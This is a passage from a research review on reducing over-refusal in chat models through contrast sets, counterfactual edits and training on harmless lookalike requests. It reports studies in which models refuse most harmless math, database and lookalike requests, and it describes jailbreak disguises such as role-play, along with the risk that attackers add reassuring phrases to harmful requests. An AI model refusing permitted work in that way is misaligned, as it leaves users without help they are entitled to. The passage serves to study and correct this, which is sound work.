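The covering arrays did better than chance, but starting with the strongest distortions beat even the best of the 64 arrays. Wan and Wang explain that the failures occurred at particular combinations of all four features (the type and strength of each distortion), which an array that covers every pair may not include. Typing errors and blur are very different from personas and stakes, so the percentages may not carry over to refusals. But developers who have records of earlier models' refusals would probably do well to first test the cells where those models failed, and to use a covering array for the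 features they know least about.

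## What have contrast sets and counterfactual examples achieved in other language tasks?

Before chat models were common, researchers tried to weaken misleading associations in text classifiers by adding or editing examples. This often worked, but some of the edited datasets created new errors.

### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a neural network that labels comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or non-toxic. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". In the 127,820 training comments, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

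The researchers listed 51 identity terms and picked those most overrepresented in toxic comments. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained these terms, enough to bring the toxic share of texts containing each term down to the dataset's average. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked were. They also balanced each term separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. Otherwise the network could have learned that the terms are harmless only in long passages.

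To test the result, they inserted identity terms into toxic and non-toxic sentence templates, which produced 77,000 sentences. For each term $t$ they compared the false positive rate with the rate for the whole set, and added up the gaps:

$$\sum_t |FPR - FPR_t|$$

The total fell from 74.13 for the original network to 52.94 for the one trained with the new passages. A control network trained with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages scored 77.72, so extra data alone did not help. Each term's gap is at most 1, so a sum over 51 terms cannot exceed 51. The published totals apparently combine ten trained copies of each network. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

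This is the closest early precedent for adding harmless requests that contain trigger words. It reduced the bias by less than a third and required a list of the affected words.

### Contrast sets

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data and has the same gaps, so a model that relies on a shortcut can score well on both. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test examples, usually so that the correct answer changed. The edited versions of an example form its contrast set. A model's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every version right, including the original.

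One contrast set contains the sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders", in which the "with" phrase describes the talks. In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A parser that always attaches the phrase to "demanded", or always to "talks", will get exactly one of the two sentences right.

Gardner and colleagues edited examples from ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The table shows four of the ten.

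| Task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Attaching phrases such as "with great urgency" | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| Reading questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The edited examples were not much harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

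Consistency would also be a useful measure for refusal. XSTest's harmful prompts are edits of its harmless ones, and a model that refuses both prompts in a pair has 50% accuracy on that pair but zero consistency. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a high score proves less than a low one, because a contrast set includes only a few of the possible edits to each example. They also advise against choosing edits because a particular model fails on them, since the test would then reflect that model's quirks. OR-Bench's hard subset has this weakness because it consists of prompts that earlier models refused.

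### Counterfactually augmented data

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used similar edits for training. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 movie reviews without making unnecessary changes. Each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Every word the worker left alone, including "sports" and "movie", now occurs as often in a positive review as in a negative one, so nobody has to list the misleading words in advance. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative opinion and "romantic" a positive one, but neither did so once the edited reviews were added.

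The table compares training sets for a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, and BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
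| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

Replacing half of the original reviews with edited ones lowered scores on the original test by less than two points and raised scores on the edited test by 33 and 9 points. Using 19,000 original reviews helped much less, presumably because they contained the same misleading associations.

The test set of edited reviews favors models trained on edited reviews, so performance on other kinds of text is better evidence. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets. Across five kinds of classifier and these three sources, training on the edited data gave worse results than training on the same amount of original data in only one of 15 comparisons.

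### Why edited pairs can work

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on a linear model with two features. The first, $x_1$, determines the label $y$, as praise determines sentiment. The second, $x_2$, has no effect on the label but is correlated with $x_1$ because both depend on a background factor $z$. With the model's coefficients set to 1 for simplicity, this gives

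$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y$$

where the $u$ terms are independent random noise. If a classifier can measure $x_1$ perfectly, the best linear prediction gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0. But suppose it can measure $x_1$ only with some error. Then $x_2$ provides extra information about the true value of $x_1$. If $z$, the noise terms and the measurement error all have a variance of 1, the best weights are 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. As the measurement error grows, the first weight approaches 0 and the second approaches 0.5.

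The two examples in an edited pair have opposite values of $x_1$ but the same value of $x_2$. The two features are therefore uncorrelated in the combined data, and the best weight for $x_2$ is zero even if the classifier measures $x_1$ badly. Intent is similarly hard to detect in a request, while a word like "kill" is easy, so a model can become more accurate on unbalanced data by using the word, even if it has also learned something about intent.

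Kaushik and colleagues tested the idea by replacing words in training reviews with random ones. Replacing the words people identified as decisive lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews by about 29 points. Replacing the other words raised accuracy on Yelp reviews by 1.5 points but lowered it on movie reviews by about 10. They acknowledge that real text is much messier than their two-feature model.

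### Why edited pairs can fail

The explanation assumes that editors change every feature that determines the label. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) examined what happens when editors change only some of these features. Their main task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

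For example, a picture caption describes two children eating a pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, and a worker makes the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Both versions contain the number "two" but have opposite labels. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to compare verbs and ignore numbers, and so miss the error in a sentence about three children.

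Joshi and He illustrate this with a toy example that has two sets of real features, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and a set of spurious features, $s$. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. Each feature equals $y$ times a fixed average, plus random noise with a variance of 1. In the original data, all three sets predict the label, and the best linear model uses all of them.

If editors reverse both $r_1$ and $r_2$ and leave $s$ alone, $s$ no longer predicts the label, and the model correctly learns not to use it. But if they reverse only $r_1$, then $r_2$ also appears equally often with each label, so the model learns to use neither $r_2$ nor the spurious features.

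Whether partial editing does more good than harm depends on how much of the real signal it covers. Let the real and spurious features have the same total strength, and let $m$ be the share of the real signal in $r_1$. Joshi and He test the models on data where $s$ is random. They measure error as the average squared difference from an ideal model's predictions, which use only the real features. The least-squares solutions give

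$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with partial edits} = \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

If the edits cover a quarter of the real signal, the second error is 0.30, almost twice the first, but it falls to about 0.07 if they cover three quarters. Solving the example under Joshi and He's stated assumptions shows that the two errors are equal at $m = 0.5$, although they give a threshold of about 0.77. By either threshold, edits that cover only a small part of the real signal do more harm than good.

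The same thing happened with real sentences. Joshi and He sorted edited pairs by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 examples at a time. The table shows its accuracy on different types of edits.

| Training examples | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation | Numbers and quantities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
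| Pairs with replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
| Pairs with replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% | 71.3% |

Training on inserted words improved accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it by 14 points on negation. Training on replaced phrases generalized better to other types of edit, probably because replacements include many kinds of change.

Increasing the variety of edits helped more than adding examples. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, adding more types of edits improved accuracy on a different collection of sentences. But edited data was better than the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, probably because workers kept making the same kinds of edits.

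Some of these habits also strengthened existing shortcuts. Sentences with "no" or "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and the edited data increased this imbalance. On sentences that contain such a word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data.

### Hate speech and sexism detection

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to detect hate speech and sexism, with and without edited posts in the training data. They tested it on posts containing identity terms or gendered words, and on HateCheck, a set of difficult cases that Röttger and colleagues published before XSTest.

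| Test | Harmless posts flagged, original data | Harmless posts flagged, with edits | Abusive posts missed, original data | Abusive posts missed, with edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

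Training on edited data reduced the share of abusive posts that the classifier missed in all four tests, and the overall scores improved. But the classifier also flagged more harmless posts in three of the tests. For a chat model, this would mean less under-refusal and more over-refusal.

Sen and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to edits that change identity or gendered words. If a worker makes a sexist post harmless by removing a gendered word, that word becomes a stronger sign of sexism. The sexism data also contained only edits from sexist to harmless.

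The improvement on HateCheck probably has a similar explanation. About 55% of the edits in the hate speech data changed emotional words and could leave the identity term in place. After training on them, BERT correctly labeled sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. Mixing different kinds of edits also reduced false alarms without lowering the overall score.

### Changing the training loss

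Better edits are expensive, so *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes the training method instead. The two texts in an edited pair differ only in the edited words, so the quickest way for a model to lower the usual classification loss is to put more weight on those words.

PairCFR adds a contrastive loss, which compares the lists of numbers that the model uses to represent texts. The loss is low when texts with the same label have similar representations and texts with different labels have dissimilar ones. Each text is compared with its edited partner and with unrelated texts. Because unrelated texts differ in many ways, the model has to use more than the edited words. The total loss is

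$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_{CL} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{CE}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ is the contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The table shows average accuracy on five test sets for natural language inference that differ from the training data.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data, usual loss | 52.4% | 64.7% |
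| Original data and paraphrases, contrastive loss added | 52.4% | 65.9% |
| Edited pairs, usual loss | 52.7% | 63.8% |
| Edited pairs, PairCFR | 55.6% | 66.8% |

BERT improved when trained with both edited pairs and a contrastive loss, but neither helped much alone. For RoBERTa, contrastive training without edited pairs produced more than half of the gain. The method seems to repair some of the damage from narrow edits, but the improvements are modest.

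More varied edits helped here too. Another model averaged 58.6% on the same five test sets when trained with one edit per original sentence, and 64.5% with four. The training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, but size does not fully explain the gain, because training on 20,000 unedited examples gave only 61.2%.

### The dispute over balanced datasets

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in tasks requiring language understanding, no single word should predict the label. "Amazing" often appears in positive reviews, but it can also be sarcastic or negated. Under this standard, each word in a two-label dataset should occur equally often with each label.

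Human choices make such a dataset hard to collect. Suppose that people discard a share $r$ of the examples in which a word appears with the label they don't expect. The expected label's share among the remaining examples with that word is then

$$p = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If they discard half, the share is 67%, however many examples they collect. More data from the same process doesn't reduce the correlation and only makes it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues therefore propose a statistical test that takes account of how common a word is:

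$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of examples with the word. For a word with a 55% share, $z$ is 1 with 100 examples, which could easily be chance, and 3.2 with 1,000. A developer could use the test to find mildly unbalanced words in refusal data, after replacing 0.5 with the dataset's overall share of harmful requests.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorize the four pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would remove that shortcut but leave longer ones. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave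 no information about the label in the text.

They also argue that full balance is undesirable because people rely on sensible defaults when context is missing. For example, most people are happy to receive a gift. When a default is too uncertain, they would rather have models decline to decide or ask the user for more information.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can improve generalization, and they make an exception for social biases, where defaults do harm. Their impossibility argument also applies to crossing only in a limited way, because in a fully crossed refusal dataset, topic, phrasing, persona and stakes together don't predict intent, but the rest of the request still does. For example, a student who makes a blunt, high-stakes chemistry request could be asking for a safe disposal method or for a poison.

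The argument about defaults is harder to answer. A dataset that made "without getting caught" independent of intent, for example, would teach a model to ignore real evidence of a harmful plan. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite Jacob Eisenstein, who concluded that identifying truly spurious correlations requires knowledge of the subject. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves which features to balance, since they can't determine this with a statistical test.

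### Predictions for refusal data

All of these experiments used classifiers that are small by current standards, and chat models write responses instead of choosing labels. The results therefore suggest hypotheses about refusal training, including training on minimal pairs.

Adding harmless requests that contain a trigger word should reduce over-refusal for that word, with little effect on ordinary requests. Dixon and colleagues' result suggests that some of the bias will remain. Trigger words the developers didn't find may keep their full effect.

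The kind of edit should matter as much as the number of edits. If developers make harmful requests harmless by deleting "kill", the word will become a stronger sign of harm, as gendered words did in the sexism data. Keeping "kill" in the harmless version should work better. If developers add the same reassuring phrase each time, such as "for a school project", the model may learn to answer any request that contains it, including harmful ones.

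Pairs that differ only in what the user wants to kill may teach a model little about claims of authorization or stated purposes, and could even make it ignore them. With a fixed budget, a few examples of many kinds of edits should work better than many examples of one kind. Developers can check this by leaving one kind of edit out of training and testing on it.

*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that edits can fail when the editor considers only the most likely context. In the paper's example, an editor assumes that a positive-sounding review is sincere and never considers that the reviewer might be sarcastic. Similarly, someone who writes harmless questions about lock picking may think only of hobbyists and leave out locksmiths, tenants and crime novelists. The paper recommends giving editors a range of contexts to cover, and a crossed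 design does this by assigning a persona to each cell.

It is unclear how much edited data would help refusal training. Edited data helped most when training sets were small, and developers often teach refusal with only a few thousand examples. But it helped BERT more than RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, and current chat models are pretrained on far more than either.

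## Does training on harmless requests that share a trigger reduce over-refusal?

In several experiments since 2024, adding harmless training requests that resemble the harmful ones has reduced over-refusal. Some over-refusal usually remains, and the model often answers a few more harmful requests. How much of the improvement comes from the resemblance is less clear, because most of these experiments also changed the amount of data, the style of the responses or the training method.

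### Removing the harm from harmful requests

Xue and colleagues made their harmless requests by having GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests. For each one, GPT-4o listed the harmless events in the request, then rewrote it, keeping those events and changing only enough to remove the harm. If GPT-4o then declined to answer the rewritten request, the researchers tried again. They call each resulting request a refusal trigger, so a trigger here is a whole request rather than a word.

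One harmful request asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The rewritten request asks how to get into the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely".

GPT-4o then rephrased each trigger at three levels of distance. Level 1 keeps every object and action but may use different words. Level 2 may drop one element, and level 3 may drop any number of them. At level 3, the filing cabinet request becomes a general question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

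Xue and colleagues fine-tuned two models to refuse the harmful requests and counted how often the models refused the triggers. They varied $\alpha$, the weight of the refusals in the training loss. One model was an "uncensored" Llama 3, already modified to refuse very little. The other was the ordinary Llama 2 chat model. For the Llama 2 model, they put a few agreeable opening words before each refusal during fine-tuning, so that it would learn to refuse even after it had started to comply.

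| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, α = 1 | Llama 3, α = 0.2 | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Training on refusals alone (α = 1) made Llama 3 refuse nearly everything in the table. With α = 0.2, refusals fell as the requests moved further from the harmful originals. But Llama 2 already refused the more distant requests less often before this training. Training raised its refusal rate by about 45, 50, 47 and 29 percentage points at the four distances, so the effect weakened only at level 3. Level 3 requests are also vaguer, which may reduce refusals regardless of distance.

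Ordinary requests that the fine-tuned Llama 2 refused had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did. This fits the idea that refusal spreads to similar requests, though it is only a correlation.

### 248 matched examples against 22,000 generic ones

If refusal spreads from harmful requests to similar harmless ones, training on helpful answers to the harmless ones should limit the spread. Xue and colleagues therefore used the triggers as the harmless part of the training data. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning.

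| Test | Before safety fine-tuning | Generic data | Matched data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koala, ordinary chat requests refused | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| GSM-8K, school math questions refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K, database requests refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench hard subset, harmless requests refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
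| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests not refused | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests not refused | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The matched data nearly eliminated refusals of math and database questions. On the harder tests, where harmless requests look harmful, the model still refused more than half. Xue and colleagues also tested three other combinations of model and training method, including a Qwen model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. These refused 52% to 57% of the hard OR-Bench prompts after training on matched data, compared with at least 98% after training on generic data. On JailbreakBench's harmless requests, they refused 18% to 75% after training on matched data.

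The matched data also made the models less safe than the generic data did. Llama 3 failed to refuse 7.95% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests after training on the matched data, compared with 1.36% after training on the generic data. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 25.33% and 8.22%, respectively.

Xue and colleagues tested their method with four training setups and five sets of harmless requests. After safety fine-tuning, the models refused these requests more often than before in 16 of the 20 cases, equally often in two and less often in two. These results mostly contradict the paper's claim that the method brings refusals of harmless requests below the rate before fine-tuning. That rate is a very demanding standard, however, because it comes from uncensored models, which also answered most harmful requests.

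The summary column, "Avg", is unreliable too. Xue and colleagues define it as the mean of two averages, one for harmful tests and one for harmless tests. The published numbers are instead the sum of the two averages in the table for supervised fine-tuning, and match neither the sum nor the mean in the table for the other methods. As a result, the untrained Llama 3 has an "Avg" of 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in the other, even though its scores on every test are identical. Recalculating the column from the individual scores still puts the matched data first in every setup, though its advantage for reinforcement learning is small (14.8 against 18.8, where lower is better).

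Keyword matching adds more uncertainty because it would count a response that apologizes and then helps as a refusal, and a safe response without a stock phrase as a failure to refuse.

A bigger concern is how badly the generic data performed. Xue and colleagues' model refused 96% of school math questions after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions, which is very unusual. It also refused 99.85% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, while Lu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B refused about 41% after training on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama-3.1-8B solved about 56% of GSM-8K's questions after safety fine-tuning with only 1,024 Alpaca examples, so it refused at most about 44%. These models had different starting points, and the GSM-8K test included worked examples in the prompt, but the gap is very large. Refusals may have had an unusually strong influence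 in Xue and colleagues' generic run, in which case it exaggerates the benefit of matching.

Their explanation for the math and database results is also incomplete. They suggest that words such as "inject" and "drop" are alarming in a safety context but harmless in technical work. That could apply to databases, but school math questions rarely contain such words and are more like Alpaca instructions than rewritten burglary requests.

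A smaller experiment gives better evidence for matching because it avoids the comparison with Alpaca. The researchers trained Llama 3 on the level 2 or level 3 rephrasings instead of the original triggers. Refusals of Koala requests rose from 21% with the original triggers to 55% with level 2 and 60% with level 3, about as high as with Alpaca. The share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 7.95% to 3.46% with level 2 and 4.23% with level 3. Even a rephrasing that drops at most one detail lost most of the benefit. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change, so the runs would be worth repeating.

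In the filing cabinet example, the original trigger contains the phrase "legally and securely", which the harmful request does not. If GPT-4o often added such reassurances, the model could learn to answer requests that contain them, and an attacker could add them to harmful requests. All the triggers also come from the same kind of edit, which Joshi and He's results suggest is a weakness.

### Leaving out one kind of request

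Another way to test whether harmless lookalikes help is to start with a dataset that contains every combination of intent and wording, then remove some of them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, an early large dataset of this kind, whose 262,000 examples cover four combinations.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain wording | 50,050 direct requests | 50,050 requests that superficially resemble harmful ones |
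| Jailbreak-style wording | 82,728 disguised requests | 78,706 requests with the same kinds of disguise |

The disguises came from tactics that real users had tried on chatbots, such as role-play and imaginary constraints. Language models applied two to seven randomly chosen tactics to each plain harmful request and similar tactics to the plain harmless ones, so elaborate framing appears in both harmful and harmless requests.

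The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples and 50,000 from each cell. They then repeated the training without some cells.

| Cells in the safety data | Plain harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Plain harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
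| None | 59.1% | 8.4% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful cells | 5.7% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Both plain cells | 1.9% | 6.4% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 10.4% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Both disguised cells | 20.8% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the training data include disguised harmless requests. Including them cut the model's refusals of such requests in the test from 54.8% to 2.8%, while the share of disguised harmful requests that it answered rose only from 1.0% to 2.5%. The model trained without them had evidently learned to refuse the jailbreak style itself.

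The plain harmless cell made much less difference. Adding it to the plain harmful cell lowered refusals on XSTest from 10.4% to 6.4%, or from 26 prompts to 16. There was little over-refusal to correct, perhaps because the 300,000 general examples already limited it. The refusals in the training data were also detailed, and *Refuse without Refusal* found that detailed refusals cause less over-refusal than stock sentences.

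Refusal did not transfer well between the two styles either. A model trained only on the plain cells answered 57.5% of disguised harmful requests, and one trained only on the disguised cells answered 20.8% of plain harmful requests. The results may be worse for disguises that people write differently, because the disguised test requests came from the same process as the training requests. Another limitation is that the plain harmless training prompts imitate XSTest's categories.

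Newer models show the same pattern, but adding harmless requests undoes less of the over-refusal. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. They generated 64 responses to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and kept the requests that sometimes but not always produced harmful responses. They then trained the model on its own safe responses to the hardest half of these requests, about 1,200 in all. In a second version, they alternated the same requests, in the same order, with an equal number of disguised harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

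| Training | Disguised harmful requests that got harmful answers | Disguised harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hard harmful requests only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| The same, with disguised harmless requests | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Adding the harmless requests removed a little over half of the new over-refusal but lost about a third of the safety gain. The choice of harmful examples also matters. When the researchers used a random half of the harmful requests instead of the hardest half, the model trained on the mix refused 30.0% of disguised harmless requests but gave harmful answers to 7.9% of harmful ones. Gupta and colleagues did not train a model on the harmful requests plus an equal number of ordinary harmless ones, so their experiment cannot show whether the shared style mattered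 or whether any helpful examples would have had the same effect.

CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues released in 2024, extends the idea beyond harmful requests to questions that a model should decline for other reasons, such as a false premise or missing information. It has about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble those questions but which the model should answer.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3 8B on UltraChat, a general chat dataset, with parts of CoCoNot. When they added only CoCoNot's refusals, the model refused 31.8% of 379 answerable contrast questions. When they also added contrast examples, it refused 18.2%. Refusals of unsafe requests stayed at 99.2%, but correct refusals of incomplete questions fell from 92.4% to 86.6%.

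In a second experiment, the model learned to decline questions about events after its training data ended. Training on 2,000 such refusals without contrast data also made it refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding one answerable question about a dated event for every refusal prevented this. Narrow contrast data can therefore prevent over-refusal on questions well outside the subject of the examples.

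### Harmless requests with careful answers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) created 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, on 44 topics, for *FalseReject*. They extracted people, places, objects and ideas from toxic prompts in existing datasets and had one language model use them to write alarming but harmless requests. A second model judged whether each request was safe, and its comments guided the next attempt. They kept a prompt only if at least one of four test models refused it and a final check found it harmless.

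The researchers paired these prompts with structured responses rather than plain helpful answers. Each response first distinguishes safe and unsafe readings of the request, then answers the safe one, explains the possible risk and ends with a caution. For reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they respond, the researchers made a separate version with a long chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1.

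Base models were fine-tuned on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The general examples came from Tulu 3 for ordinary models and OpenThoughts for reasoning models. The table gives "useful safety rates" for Llama-3 8B, where higher is better on every test.

| Training data | OR-Bench hard subset (harmless) | FalseReject test (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | SORRY-Bench (harmful) |
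| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 | 44.6% | 57.4% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 64.7% | 98.8% | 100% | 95.6% |
| OpenThoughts | 98.3% | 97.3% | 17.1% | 32.9% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

For the ordinary model, FalseReject reduced over-refusal without reducing measured safety. It helped much less on OR-Bench than on its own test, so part of the gain is specific to prompts like those in that test. OR-Bench isn't fully independent, because it is one of the datasets FalseReject drew material from.

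The reasoning model instead became more cautious. When trained only on general reasoning examples, it answered most harmful requests, but adding FalseReject raised its AdvBench score from 17.1% to 100%. FalseReject contains only prompts that its creators considered harmless, so the model must have learned this caution from the dataset's responses.

However, the useful safety rate counts "safe partial compliance", meaning a response that engages with the request but avoids harmful content, as a success for both harmful and harmless requests. A model that always gave a cautious partial answer would score 100% on every test. Since FalseReject trains models to respond this way, the near-perfect scores do not show that the trained model can tell the two kinds of request apart, and its users might still get less help than they wanted. A separate test with four jailbreak methods found no increase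 in successful attacks, and for Qwen2.5-7B one method's success rate fell from 51.5% to 45.5%.

### Separating harmful from harmless before safety training

All of these methods change which examples the model learns to answer or refuse. Lu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead add a stage before safety fine-tuning, called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR). In this stage, the model learns to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones that resemble them.

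The method rests on an account of how refusal spreads. Training on a harmful request $x$ changes the model's weights, and this also changes how likely it is to refuse another request $x'$. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $K$ measures the similarity of the two requests' gradients, which describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. Lu and colleagues found that $K$ was high between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and that it hardly changed during ordinary safety fine-tuning. If so, each new refusal of a harmful request also pushes the model toward refusing its lookalikes.

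DCR tries to reduce $K$ before normal safety fine-tuning. It applies a contrastive loss, as in PairCFR, to hidden states from a middle layer of the model to push harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes apart. The push is strongest for the pairs that the model represents most similarly. DCR freezes the later layers during this stage.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, moving the hidden states apart lowers an upper bound on $K$. This does not guarantee that $K$ itself falls, but it did fall in their measurements. They measured it on prompts from XSTest, whose harmless prompts they had also used in the contrastive stage.

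Lu and colleagues compared DCR with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with safety fine-tuning that added the same 250 harmless XSTest prompts to the data. The table shows average over-refusal on four test sets not used in training: CoCoNot, OR-Bench's hard subset, OKTest and PHTest.

| Model | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Harmless prompts added | DCR first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.5% | 22.5% | 11.8% |
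| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.3% | 18.3% | 8.5% |

DCR roughly halved over-refusal, while adding the prompts as ordinary data helped only one of the three models. Safety changed little for the two larger models. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 95% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 94% after DCR. DCR lowered general quality somewhat. A language model judge preferred Llama's responses after DCR to those after ordinary fine-tuning in 46% of comparisons, and Llama's score on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

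This is only weak evidence that the training objective matters more than the data. The added prompts made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning examples, and they evidently had little effect, since Qwen2.5-7B still refused 26% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on those same prompts. Giving them more weight or including more copies might have worked better. The contrastive stage also used 500 harmful requests that were not in the other versions' training data.

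### Pairing, extra data or the training objective

The amount of data alone does not explain the improvements. Jain and colleagues' model had already been trained on a large general chat dataset, and adding about 1,000 contrast examples still cut over-refusal by more than 40%. Xue and colleagues' rephrasing experiment supports the same conclusion.

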